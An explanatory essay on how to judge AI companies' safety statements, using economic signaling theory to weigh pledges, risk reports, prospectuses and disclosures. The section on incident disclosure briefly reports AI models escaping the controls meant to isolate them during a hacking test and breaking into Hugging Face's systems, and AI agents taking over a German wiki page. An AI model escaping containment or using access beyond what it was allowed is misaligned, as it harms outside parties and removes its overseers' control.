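# How to read AI companies' public safety statements: who they address and when to believe them

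## What AI companies say about safety, and who is listening

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish a great deal about the dangers of their products. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. They write about cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Some of their leaders think the worst case is human extinction. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

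AI companies began most of this publishing voluntarily. Anthropic issued its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. California and the European Union now regulate part of it, but the companies still decide most of what they say and when they say it.

There is some reason to doubt that AI companies' conduct matches their safety statements, so readers can't simply take the companies' word for it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The Institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, reassuring messages from the leadership diverged from the company's commercial conduct and its stance on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The Institute is an advocacy group rather than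 a neutral auditor, and it gives companies credit for answering its own survey.

### The main forms of statement

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is one example; version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Much of it is a table, with one column for Anthropic's own commitments and another for measures it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters on the model's answers, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security controls.

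A system card gives the test results for one model at its release. A risk report is broader. In it, the company assesses how dangerous its current models are and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. Anthropic promises one every three to six months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, assesses the risks of a single model. OpenAI rated that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level it had never assigned before. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

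Executive essays are looser and more personal. Five days after the Astra assessment, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

AI companies often make their pledges to governments at summits. They made voluntary safety commitments at international AI meetings in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Shortly before the next meeting, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) published its own assessment of its progress on those commitments.

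Testimony gives the company less control. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, the senators chose the questions. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress can also face prosecution. Companies also deal with legislators outside hearings. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI remained most supportive of bipartisan talks in that committee.

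A company files a prospectus, formally a Form S-1, with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and it is legally liable for misleading statements in the document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to threats to the company's business, by Nolan's count, and tells investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

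In an incident disclosure, a company reports that something went wrong. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in as evidence of growing risk and a reason for new safeguards. But companies choose which incidents to disclose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that evidence had since emerged of another group of OpenAI agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had kept to itself. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included a section on incident response and disclosure.

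### What each audience controls, and what it can check

Anyone can read these documents. The intended audience of a statement is narrower: it is the group whose decision the company wants to change.

Employees and recruits can withhold their labor, which is scarce, and employees can also embarrass the company by criticizing it publicly when they leave. Employees see more than anyone else. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 staff and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Employees can sometimes check in person what outsiders can only argue about. For example, in August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*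 (2026). Recruits have to rely on friends inside the company or on the public record.

Investors control very large sums of capital. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Investors can read audited accounts but have no comparable way to check whether a model is safe. Their main protection is the right to sue later if the company misled them.

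Business customers decide whether to pay an AI company and on what terms. They can test a model on their own work, but they do not see how the company trained it or what its unreleased models do. They can try to use contracts to protect themselves against what they cannot check. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and that it warns investors the resulting fight could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protections.

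Regulators can stop a product. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security. The department has since lifted the order. Legislators write the rules that regulators enforce. Where a statute allows it, officials can demand documents and access that no journalist will get, but they need technical staff to make sense of what they receive. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to strengthen the public institutions that would test models before release.

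Rival companies control their own speed, which matters to any company that says it would slow down if the others did. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all supported having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms each can verify, and that none has offered to go first. Rivals have the expertise to scrutinize published test results and can try each other's released models, but they know much less about what the others are training. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has such a lead.

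The general public controls votes, subscriptions and goodwill, but it can check almost nothing beyond how a chatbot answers. To check anything else, it depends on journalists, academics and people who have quit the companies.

These groups overlap. Employees often own shares, and senators read prospectuses. Employees can see what happens inside the company, so they are usually best placed to spot a false statement, but the power to punish one usually lies with governments.

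### Four questions that readers often merge

A safety statement raises four questions. Is it true? Is it sincere, meaning that the people making it believe the claim or intend to keep the promise? Whom does the company want to influence? And will the company act on it?

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, announces: "We tested our new model and found that it gives no serious help to anyone building a biological weapon. If a future model fails this test, we will not release it."

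Northlake's head of safety wrote the announcement and believed all of it. But the testers had used clumsy prompts, and a skilled user could get serious help from the model, so the claim was false. The announcement was meant for legislators, and Northlake's policy staff emailed it to a state legislature's technology committee the day before a vote on compulsory outside testing. Two years later, a new model failed the test just as a rival released a stronger one, and Northlake broke its promise by releasing its model anyway.

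In a different version of this case, the testing was thorough and the claim is true, but an executive added the promise with no intention of keeping it, to reassure a hospital chain that was about to sign a contract. The chain's lawyers copied the promise into the contract. When a later model fails, Northlake holds it back because a breach would cost more than a delay. The same two sentences, now aimed at a customer, contain a true claim and an insincere promise that the company keeps.

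Confusing these questions leads to two common mistakes. Critics who show that a company wanted to sway a vote tend to think they have refuted what it said, though they have learned nothing about whether the model is dangerous. Admirers who are convinced that a safety team means well tend to trust its promises, even though someone else may decide whether to keep them.

### Why intent stays hidden

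Outsiders can see a text, its date, where it appeared and what the company did next, but not the motive behind it, and the same text usually fits several motives. For example, when Amodei issued warnings in the fall of 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of an "alarmist approach" and called the comments "panic-inducing", Stan reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026). Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, thought both companies were seeking public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, read the prospectus and, unlike the senator, complained that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

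On the charitable reading, Amodei believes the warnings, and the prospectus sounds calmer because securities lawyers worked on it. On the skeptical reading, Anthropic emphasizes the danger to people who might give it favorable rules and downplays it to people who might invest. Both readings predict much the same documents. Internal drafts and emails could show which is right, but they rarely become public unless a court orders it. The other useful evidence is a case in which a warning hurts Anthropic's standing with the people who hear it. Economists who study signaling similarly ask what a speaker would lose by making a statement they did not mean.

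Speaking of what "the company" wants is also misleading, because many people with different jobs shape each text. At Anthropic, subject experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it before it goes to the board. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards. Under the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Lawyers also influence the wording. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, it used a few flat sentences and cited Rule 135, the securities rule under which it was publishing them. The tone is flat because of the rule, so it isn't evidence of how anyone at the company felt.

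OpenAI offered a clearer example on September 6, 2026, when it published two posts. Kahn reports that in the unsigned one, the company wrote that its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labor, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The other was Pachocki's essay, in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. OpenAI may be letting its chief scientist voice a real worry, or it may want credit for both speed and caution. Pachocki's wording helps a little, because it separates a company promise that people can hold OpenAI to from his own opinion. He writes "OpenAI will" when he commits the company to withholding further scaling as needed, and "I believe" when he says that broader interventions are required.

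A statement can serve several purposes and still be honest. Anthropic openly says it publishes its safety goals because they may inform industry and policy debate, and because they act as a "forcing function" inside the company for work that can conflict with commercial priorities. A safety researcher who wants staff and computing power can point colleagues to a public target. In September 2026 a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and a spokesperson answered that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That reply had to address worried staff, prospective shareholders and newspaper readers at once, and it could still have been true.

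In the policy paper for governments, OpenAI also used the Hugging Face break-in, its own failure, to argue for stronger standards across the industry. This is convenient for OpenAI, since the same rules would bind its competitors, but the argument may still be sound.

A company is dishonest when it tells two audiences things that cannot both be true, or withholds from one of them a fact that would change that audience's decision. Writing separate documents for separate readers does not prove that a company has done either. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework written around California and EU law, and said openly that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone can compare the two documents for contradictions, but outsiders cannot do this with an assurance given privately to a customer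 or a senator.

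## When a safety statement carries information

Comparing a company's documents can expose contradictions, but a careless company can easily publish consistent safety documents, and careful companies struggle to prove that they are careful. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers, governments and competitors would all benefit if a developer could credibly show that its systems are not a significant danger to third parties.

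Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. They call a statement or act a signal if others use it to infer something they cannot see directly, such as how careful a company is. Whether to believe a signal depends mostly on how much an insincere company would lose by sending the same one.

### Who can afford to make a pledge

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In the paper's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and education does not change what either group produces. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2.

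Suppose the employer guesses that anyone with an education level of at least *y\** is productive, and pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1. Reaching *y\** earns a worker 1 extra. Less productive workers won't study if *y\** is more than 1, and productive workers will study if *y\**/2 is less than 1. So for any threshold between 1 and 2, only productive workers study, the employer's guess is right, and nobody has a reason to change. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of worker behave differently.

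A safety pledge can work the same way. Suppose that promising to let outside experts test every model brings a company trust worth 10. A careful company already does most of the work, so the pledge costs it 4. A careless company would have to rebuild its testing and delay its products, at a cost of 14. The careful company would gain 6 by pledging, and the careless one would lose 4. Only the careful company pledges, so outsiders can believe the pledge.

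If the benefit rises to 20, perhaps because a large government contract depends on the pledge, the careful company gains 16 and the careless one gains 6, so both pledge. Economists call this pooling, and the pledge no longer helps anyone tell the companies apart. The same happens if the benefit stays at 10 but the careless company cuts its cost to 6, for instance by choosing lenient testers.

A pledge distinguishes a careful company from a careless one only if its benefit is greater than its cost to the careful company and less than its cost to the careless one. If the pledge costs each company 9 and brings a benefit of 10, both will make it, even though it is expensive. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a careless company might spend the same amount if the publicity were worth it.

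Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model of job-market signaling. Job seekers are numerous and enter the market rarely, so they have little reason to build a reputation for honest signaling. In the model, the cost of a signal makes it credible instead. AI companies are few and publish often, so a record of accuracy can give readers some of the assurance that signaling costs give employers.

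Signaling can also be wasteful. If there are equal numbers of each kind of worker, an employer with no information would pay everyone 1.5. With signaling, the productive workers earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so even they end up worse off. By the same logic, costly audits could leave careful AI companies worse off than if nobody had asked for proof, although the public might still gain from knowing which companies are careful.

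### How much to believe

Most real statements fall between perfect separation and complete pooling. Readers can weigh them using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose 30% of AI companies are careful. All the careful companies issue a certain safety statement, and so do half of the careless ones. Out of 100 companies, 30 careful and 35 careless ones issue it. Seeing the statement therefore raises the chance that a company is careful from 30% to 30 in 65, or about 46%, which means the company is still more likely to be careless.

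If only one careless company in ten issued the statement, the figure would be 81%, but if all of them did, it would stay at 30%. So before giving a company credit for a statement, a reader should ask how often a careless company would publish the same thing.

The answer also affects what a pledge is worth. Suppose the pledge in the earlier case brings the full 20 only when outsiders are certain that the company is careful, and proportionally less when they are unsure. If every company pledged, outsiders would put the chance that a pledging company is careful at 30%, and the pledge would bring only 6. Careless companies, which lose 14 by pledging, would drop out until only about 18% of them were still pledging. Outsiders would then put the chance at 70%, the pledge would bring 14, and a careless company would just break even. A pledge can stay partly reliable, and still useful, for a long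 time.

Free claims tend to carry less information. MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes an online labor platform where workers could mark themselves, at no charge, as available for 30 or more hours a week. At first, employers invited these workers more often, and the workers were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers chose this label, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed limited availability.

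New technology can make a signal easy to produce when it used to take effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated a job market in which language models had made written applications useless as evidence of ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Safety reports may similarly lose value. If an AI model can draft a long, well-organized risk report in an afternoon, length and polish are no longer evidence that anyone did the underlying work.

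### What survives when talk is free

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and faces no direct penalty if it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that Crawford and Sobel also found that communication can be more precise when interests are closer.

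Suppose a new model's danger is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. Only the company knows the level. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so it sets them at the average danger it expects after hearing the company. The company wants rules 10 points looser than the danger warrants, but no looser than that, because a disaster would hurt it too.

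The company can't credibly report an exact danger level. If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, a company with a danger level of 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, and the company would then understate the danger by more.

A rough statement can still carry information. Suppose the company says only "high" or "low", and the dividing line is at 70. After "low", the regulator expects a danger between 0 and 70 and sets strictness at 35. After "high", it sets strictness at 85. A company whose model has a danger of 80 would like strictness of 70. It finds 85 somewhat too strict but 35 far too loose, so it admits that the danger is high. At exactly 70, the company would like strictness of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, which is why the line is there.

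If the company wanted rules only 5 points looser, it could credibly use three grades instead of two. The regulator could learn nothing from the company's statements if the company wanted rules 25 or more points looser. Even when their interests are close, the regulator may ignore everything the company says, and then the company has no reason to choose its words carefully.

With the line at 70, a company that prefers looser rules will put moderately dangerous models in the "low" category. A "low" rating should therefore reassure a regulator less than the word suggests, while the regulator should take an admission of high danger seriously. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra looks like such an admission, but the inference is weaker when a statement has more than one audience, since investors may take a danger rating as a sign of a powerful product.

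Trager cites the economist Marco Battaglini's finding that when several issues are at stake and more than one expert gives an opinion, the listener can sometimes learn everything the experts know. This is one reason to read a company's account alongside an independent evaluator's.

Lying in a safety statement often carries some risk for a company, because it can lead to prosecution or public criticism from employees. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models such cases by assuming that the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth. In the model, speakers still exaggerate, and listeners allow for it.

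As a simplified example, suppose true safety grades run from 1 to 5 and every company claims one grade more than it deserves. Listeners know this and subtract one, so they correctly read a claim of 3 as a 2. The company with a 2 still has to exaggerate, because if it claimed a 2, listeners would take it for a 1. Companies with a 4 and companies with a 5 both claim a 5, since the scale goes no higher, and listeners can't tell them apart. In Kartik's model, the more a company loses by lying, the smaller this group at the top becomes. Phrases such as "industry-leading safeguards" are therefore least informative where companies lose little by lying, because so many of them can use the same words.

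### When silence is evidence

When a claim is easy to verify, a company's main choice is whether to publish it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that readers can then learn a lot from silence.

Suppose five companies have taken the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Outsiders know that all five took it, and they can confirm any score that a company publishes. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume that each scored the average, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. Outsiders then lower their estimate of the three silent companies to 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. The estimate falls to 30, and the company with 40 publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, so outsiders can infer that it scored lowest.

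This reasoning fails if outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to hide. Suppose each company has only a 50% chance of having taken the test. A company that scored 40 can then stay silent and pass for one that never took it. Outsiders estimate a silent company's score at about 51, so companies that scored 20 or 40 stay silent and only those that scored 60 or more publish. A law that required testing could therefore lead companies to publish more results, even if it did not require them to. Similarly, outsiders could learn nothing from OpenAI's silence about its agents taking over a German wiki page, because they did not know that anything had happened.

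The argument also requires that publishing a result have few drawbacks. A company may have good reasons to withhold one, for example if it would show attackers how to get past a safeguard, and a careless company can give the same reason. If outsiders can't confirm published results, a company can claim a good result whether or not it got one. Outsiders also have to notice what is missing, which is hard when companies publish different tests under different names. And they need to agree on what a good result is, since a high score on a hacking test may please a customer that wants a capable model and alarm a regulator.

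### Four ways to pay for a signal

Companies that want outsiders to believe their statements can give something up to make them or accept a penalty for breaking them. Much of the theory of how to do this comes from the study of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a state's leader can convince another state that a threat or commitment is serious. The leader can tie hands by making a public promise that brings a penalty, usually from voters, only if the leader breaks it. Or the leader can sink costs by paying at the start, for example to mobilize troops.

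Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the model's reasoning for ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. The other two combinations of timing and dependence give two more mechanisms. With installment costs, the sender must keep paying over time. With reducible costs, the sender pays at the start and can later recover some or all of the money by keeping its word.

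In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The examples below are theirs.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
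| Sunk cost | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No | Long-running verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes, the sender recovers money by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET's summary defines costly signals as those for which the sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, this describes only tying hands, since a company that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its promises.

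Each mechanism can fail. A public commitment works only if someone would notice and punish a breach. A sunk cost helps only if a careless company would have been less willing to pay it. Installments can stop, as when a company announces yearly audits but cancels them after two years. Quek observes that a sender may therefore need to tie its hands to make its installments believable. An audit contract with a large cancellation fee would tie the company's hands in this way.

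Quek's everyday example of a reducible cost is the effort of packing before threatening to move out after a quarrel. That effort is useful only to someone who then leaves. Interpretability research, which aims to explain how a model produces its answers, should likewise be worth more to a company that plans to examine its models before release. But the same tools can help engineers build better products, so a careless company may also recover what it spent.

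Most real signals combine several mechanisms. For example, when an AI company opens a testing laboratory, the construction is a sunk cost and the salaries are installment costs. If the company has publicly promised to test every model there, it has also tied its hands.

### Whether observers respond

A signal can be sound in theory and still convince nobody. Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that an invented Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that X's threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

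| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a small cost was no more convincing than none. A small cost may suggest that the sender was unwilling to accept a larger one. The exception was reducible costs, where even a low cost raised the rating by almost a full point.

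Quek (2021) wrote in the published version's abstract that each mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high. The evidence for installment costs is weak. A high installment cost scored half a point higher than a low one, but its lead over a threat with no cost was small enough to be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

In the first column of results, where the cost is zero, all four threats are economically identical, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned participants at random, so the wording probably caused much of this gap, which is as large as some of the effects of cost. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

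People do not always act on their impressions, either. In earlier experiments that Quek describes, participants played a game as senders or receivers. Senders were more likely to sink costs when Quek had randomly given them high resolve, so the signal did carry information. But receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had sunk costs, and about half of those who received a threat that cost the sender nothing backed down.

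None of these participants was judging an AI company. They also knew the exact cost of each signal, whereas an outsider who reads that a company has delayed a model has to guess what the delay cost.

### Claude's delay and the GPT-4 system card

That difficulty affects the best-known attempt to apply the theory to AI companies, a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner that compares two of them. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but the brief judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. ChatGPT ran on an older model that customers already used widely, so OpenAI presumably saw no need to publish similarly detailed tests for it. But ChatGPT's success appeared to set off a rush among competitors.

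Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief treated this as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue, and praised the company for avoiding the kind of "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because OpenAI also delayed its launch. It stated in the system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching GPT-4, and a delay that long costs money too. How informative Anthropic's delay is depends on what the company gave up. A charitable reader would say that Claude was ready and Anthropic sacrificed an early lead in a huge market. A skeptic would say that a young company with an unfinished product lost little by waiting and gained a reputation for restraint that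 later helped it hire and raise money. Internal records of when engineers considered Claude ready and what sales Anthropic expected could show which reading is right.

The brief caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner sat on its board. *The New York Times* reported that Altman met Toner about the brief a few weeks before the board fired him in November 2023, and complained in an email to colleagues that it seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. According to Futurism, he also said the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner told the board she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for academics.

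Altman's worry makes sense in signaling terms. A competitor would criticize OpenAI whether or not the criticism was fair, so a regulator can discount what it says. A director who criticizes her own company has much less to gain, so a regulator may reasonably take her more seriously.

Quartz reported that Toner later accused Altman of lying to other board members to try to get her removed over the paper. A person familiar with Altman's view conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. People familiar with the board's discussions said the episode was one of several that had made the directors lose trust in Altman, but did not by itself lead them to fire him. He returned to the company within days of being fired.

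### When the insincere have more to gain

In the pledge example, both companies got the same benefit from trust, but sometimes the insincere sender gains more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies an extreme case by building and solving a game for each of the four mechanisms. The senders are states rather than companies. State A is about to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to convince State B that it will not use that power to dominate B. State B must decide whether to start a war before that happens, which would reduce each side's payoff by *c*. If B holds back, an aggressive A could gain *V* by dominating B, while a restrained A would gain nothing from doing so.

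Sunk and installment costs fail as signals in this setting. A restrained A will spend up to *c* on a signal that prevents war. An aggressive A will spend up to *c* + *V*, because it avoids the war and also gets its chance to dominate. The aggressive state will spend anything the restrained state would, so the spending doesn't help B tell them apart.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work, but for a different reason. If A would lose at least *V* by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A does better by keeping it. State B still can't tell which type of state it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The aggressive type reveals itself only if it fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, partly because A has already handed over the money and nobody needs to be willing to punish it later. It is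 hard to make the sum large enough, though, because the future gains could far exceed anything a government would agree to put at risk today.

They also show that if A's character can change, state B should hold back only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no more than what B would lose by going to war divided by what it would lose by being dominated. If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, a chance above 10% is enough to make B attack, even if A was sincere when it made its promise.

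AI companies can pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the earlier pledge persuades legislators to drop a bill that would cost a careful company 10 and a careless one 20. The pledge still costs them 4 and 14, so each gains 6 by making it, and legislators can't tell from the pledge which company is careful. Companies also get new chief executives and investors, who may not share their predecessors' intentions. But a company, unlike a powerful state, answers to courts. Even if customers or governments can't judge its sincerity, they can write a contract or a law that makes breaking the promise cost more than keeping it.

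## How to tell which audience a statement is for

Most of the models described so far have one speaker and one listener. A published safety statement has many readers, and a company that would mislead one group in private may have to be honest when another group is also listening. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when this happens.

### One message, two audiences

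Suppose a company tests a new model and finds a dangerous flaw. It can announce "danger" or "no danger", and nobody else can check the result. If investors believe "no danger", the company gains 2. If its staff believe it, they leave the flaw unfixed and the company loses 3. When a test finds no flaw, the company wants everyone to know.

In private, the company would tell staff the truth, but it would tell investors "no danger" whatever the test had found, so investors would learn nothing. When it makes one announcement to both, a lie would gain it 2 from investors and lose it 3 from staff, so it admits the flaw. Investors can therefore believe a public announcement, even though they should ignore the same words in a private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline, because the presence of staff keeps the company honest with investors.

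Now suppose the investors' belief is worth 5. A lie that both groups believed would gain 5 and lose 3, so the company would announce "no danger" after any test. Staff realize this and stop believing its announcements, although they would still believe a private warning. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They expect such a company to tell its staff the truth in private and publish nothing informative. So if a company's public statements about a serious problem are bland, it may be making franker ones internally. But the model doesn't include leaks, and a company that expects its memos to leak may stop being frank with its staff too.

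In this model, a company with no reason to lie to either group in private has none in public either, but this doesn't always hold. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of sender instead of two and found cases where private statements can convey information but no public statement is credible.

Speaking to two audiences at once can also keep a company honest when it would lie to either one alone. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Suppose a new model is either powerful or ordinary. If a regulator believes it is powerful, it imposes rules that cost the company 4. If investors believe it is powerful, the company gains 6 if they are right but only 3 if they are wrong, because they soon find out that it is ordinary. In private, the company would tell investors that every model is powerful and tell the regulator that every model is ordinary.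 A public statement reaches both, so calling the model powerful gains the company 2 if the claim is true and loses it 1 if the claim is false. The company therefore does better by telling the truth.

Opposing pressures alone don't make a statement believable, though. If investors' belief that a model is powerful were worth 6 to the company whether or not it was true, the company would call every model powerful. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra may have impressed investors and alarmed regulators, but those reactions make the rating more believable only if a false rating would have benefited OpenAI less than a true one.

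A speaker sometimes does best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will leave if sure of losing. A boss who wants to keep both does better by not making clear who will get it. An AI company that wants cautious researchers to join and impatient investors to invest has a similar reason to let each group assume it will get what it wants.

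Battaglini and Makarov tested the theory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010) on 48 Princeton students, who played for money, first in pairs and then in groups with one sender and two receivers. They made ten comparisons between private and public messages. The change in senders' honesty, or lack of change, matched the theory's prediction in all ten comparisons. For receivers' trust, the prediction held in eight.

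In one of the two exceptions, receivers' trust rose as predicted, but only from 85% in private to 92% in public, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had already trusted the private messages more than they should have. In the other exception, the sender stood to gain 25 points if one receiver learned the truth and 15 if the other was wrong. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the receiver they had a reason to mislead acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. Players improved with practice. A regulator who dismisses a public safety warning because the company has a reason to mislead regulators could be making the same mistake.

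### Marks of an intended audience

To use this reasoning, an outsider has to work out which audiences a company cares about. Companies seldom announce this, but where, when and how they publish gives some clues.

Venue is the easiest clue to see. A technical paper mostly reaches researchers, while a blog post can reach anyone. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it and later sued it. In January 2026, he quoted a colleague's private notes in a court filing, and OpenAI responded on its own website with *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Posting it there shows that OpenAI wanted readers besides the judge, but they could have been employees, investors or future jurors. Venue can also mislead, because a company may send a document to an official body mainly to get newspaper coverage.

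Timing seems to be a better clue to a statement's audience, especially when the company departs from its routine. If a company publishes a statement the day before a vote or during a staff revolt, the event probably had something to do with it. But large AI companies are rarely far from a launch, a funding round or a hearing. If a company has twelve such events spread evenly over a year, a statement published on a random day has a nearly even chance of falling within a week of one. So if an Anthropic risk report comes out on schedule just before a share sale, outsiders can infer little from the date. They would have more reason to look for an explanation if it came out two months early.

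Vocabulary can show the intended audience, since few people outside finance talk about "material adverse effects" and few outside security talk about "threat actors". But it can also just reflect who wrote the text, since lawyers may use legal language for any audience.

A statement's legal status shows who could punish the company if it is false, such as investors for a prospectus. But the law often determines both the official audience and the wording, as with Anthropic's flat announcement under Rule 135, so readers may learn nothing from formal language about what the company hoped to achieve.

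The order in which people hear something can show whose reaction mattered. In May 2026, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Executives may have wanted to avoid the board's objections, or they may have thought ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, was too minor to mention. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him.

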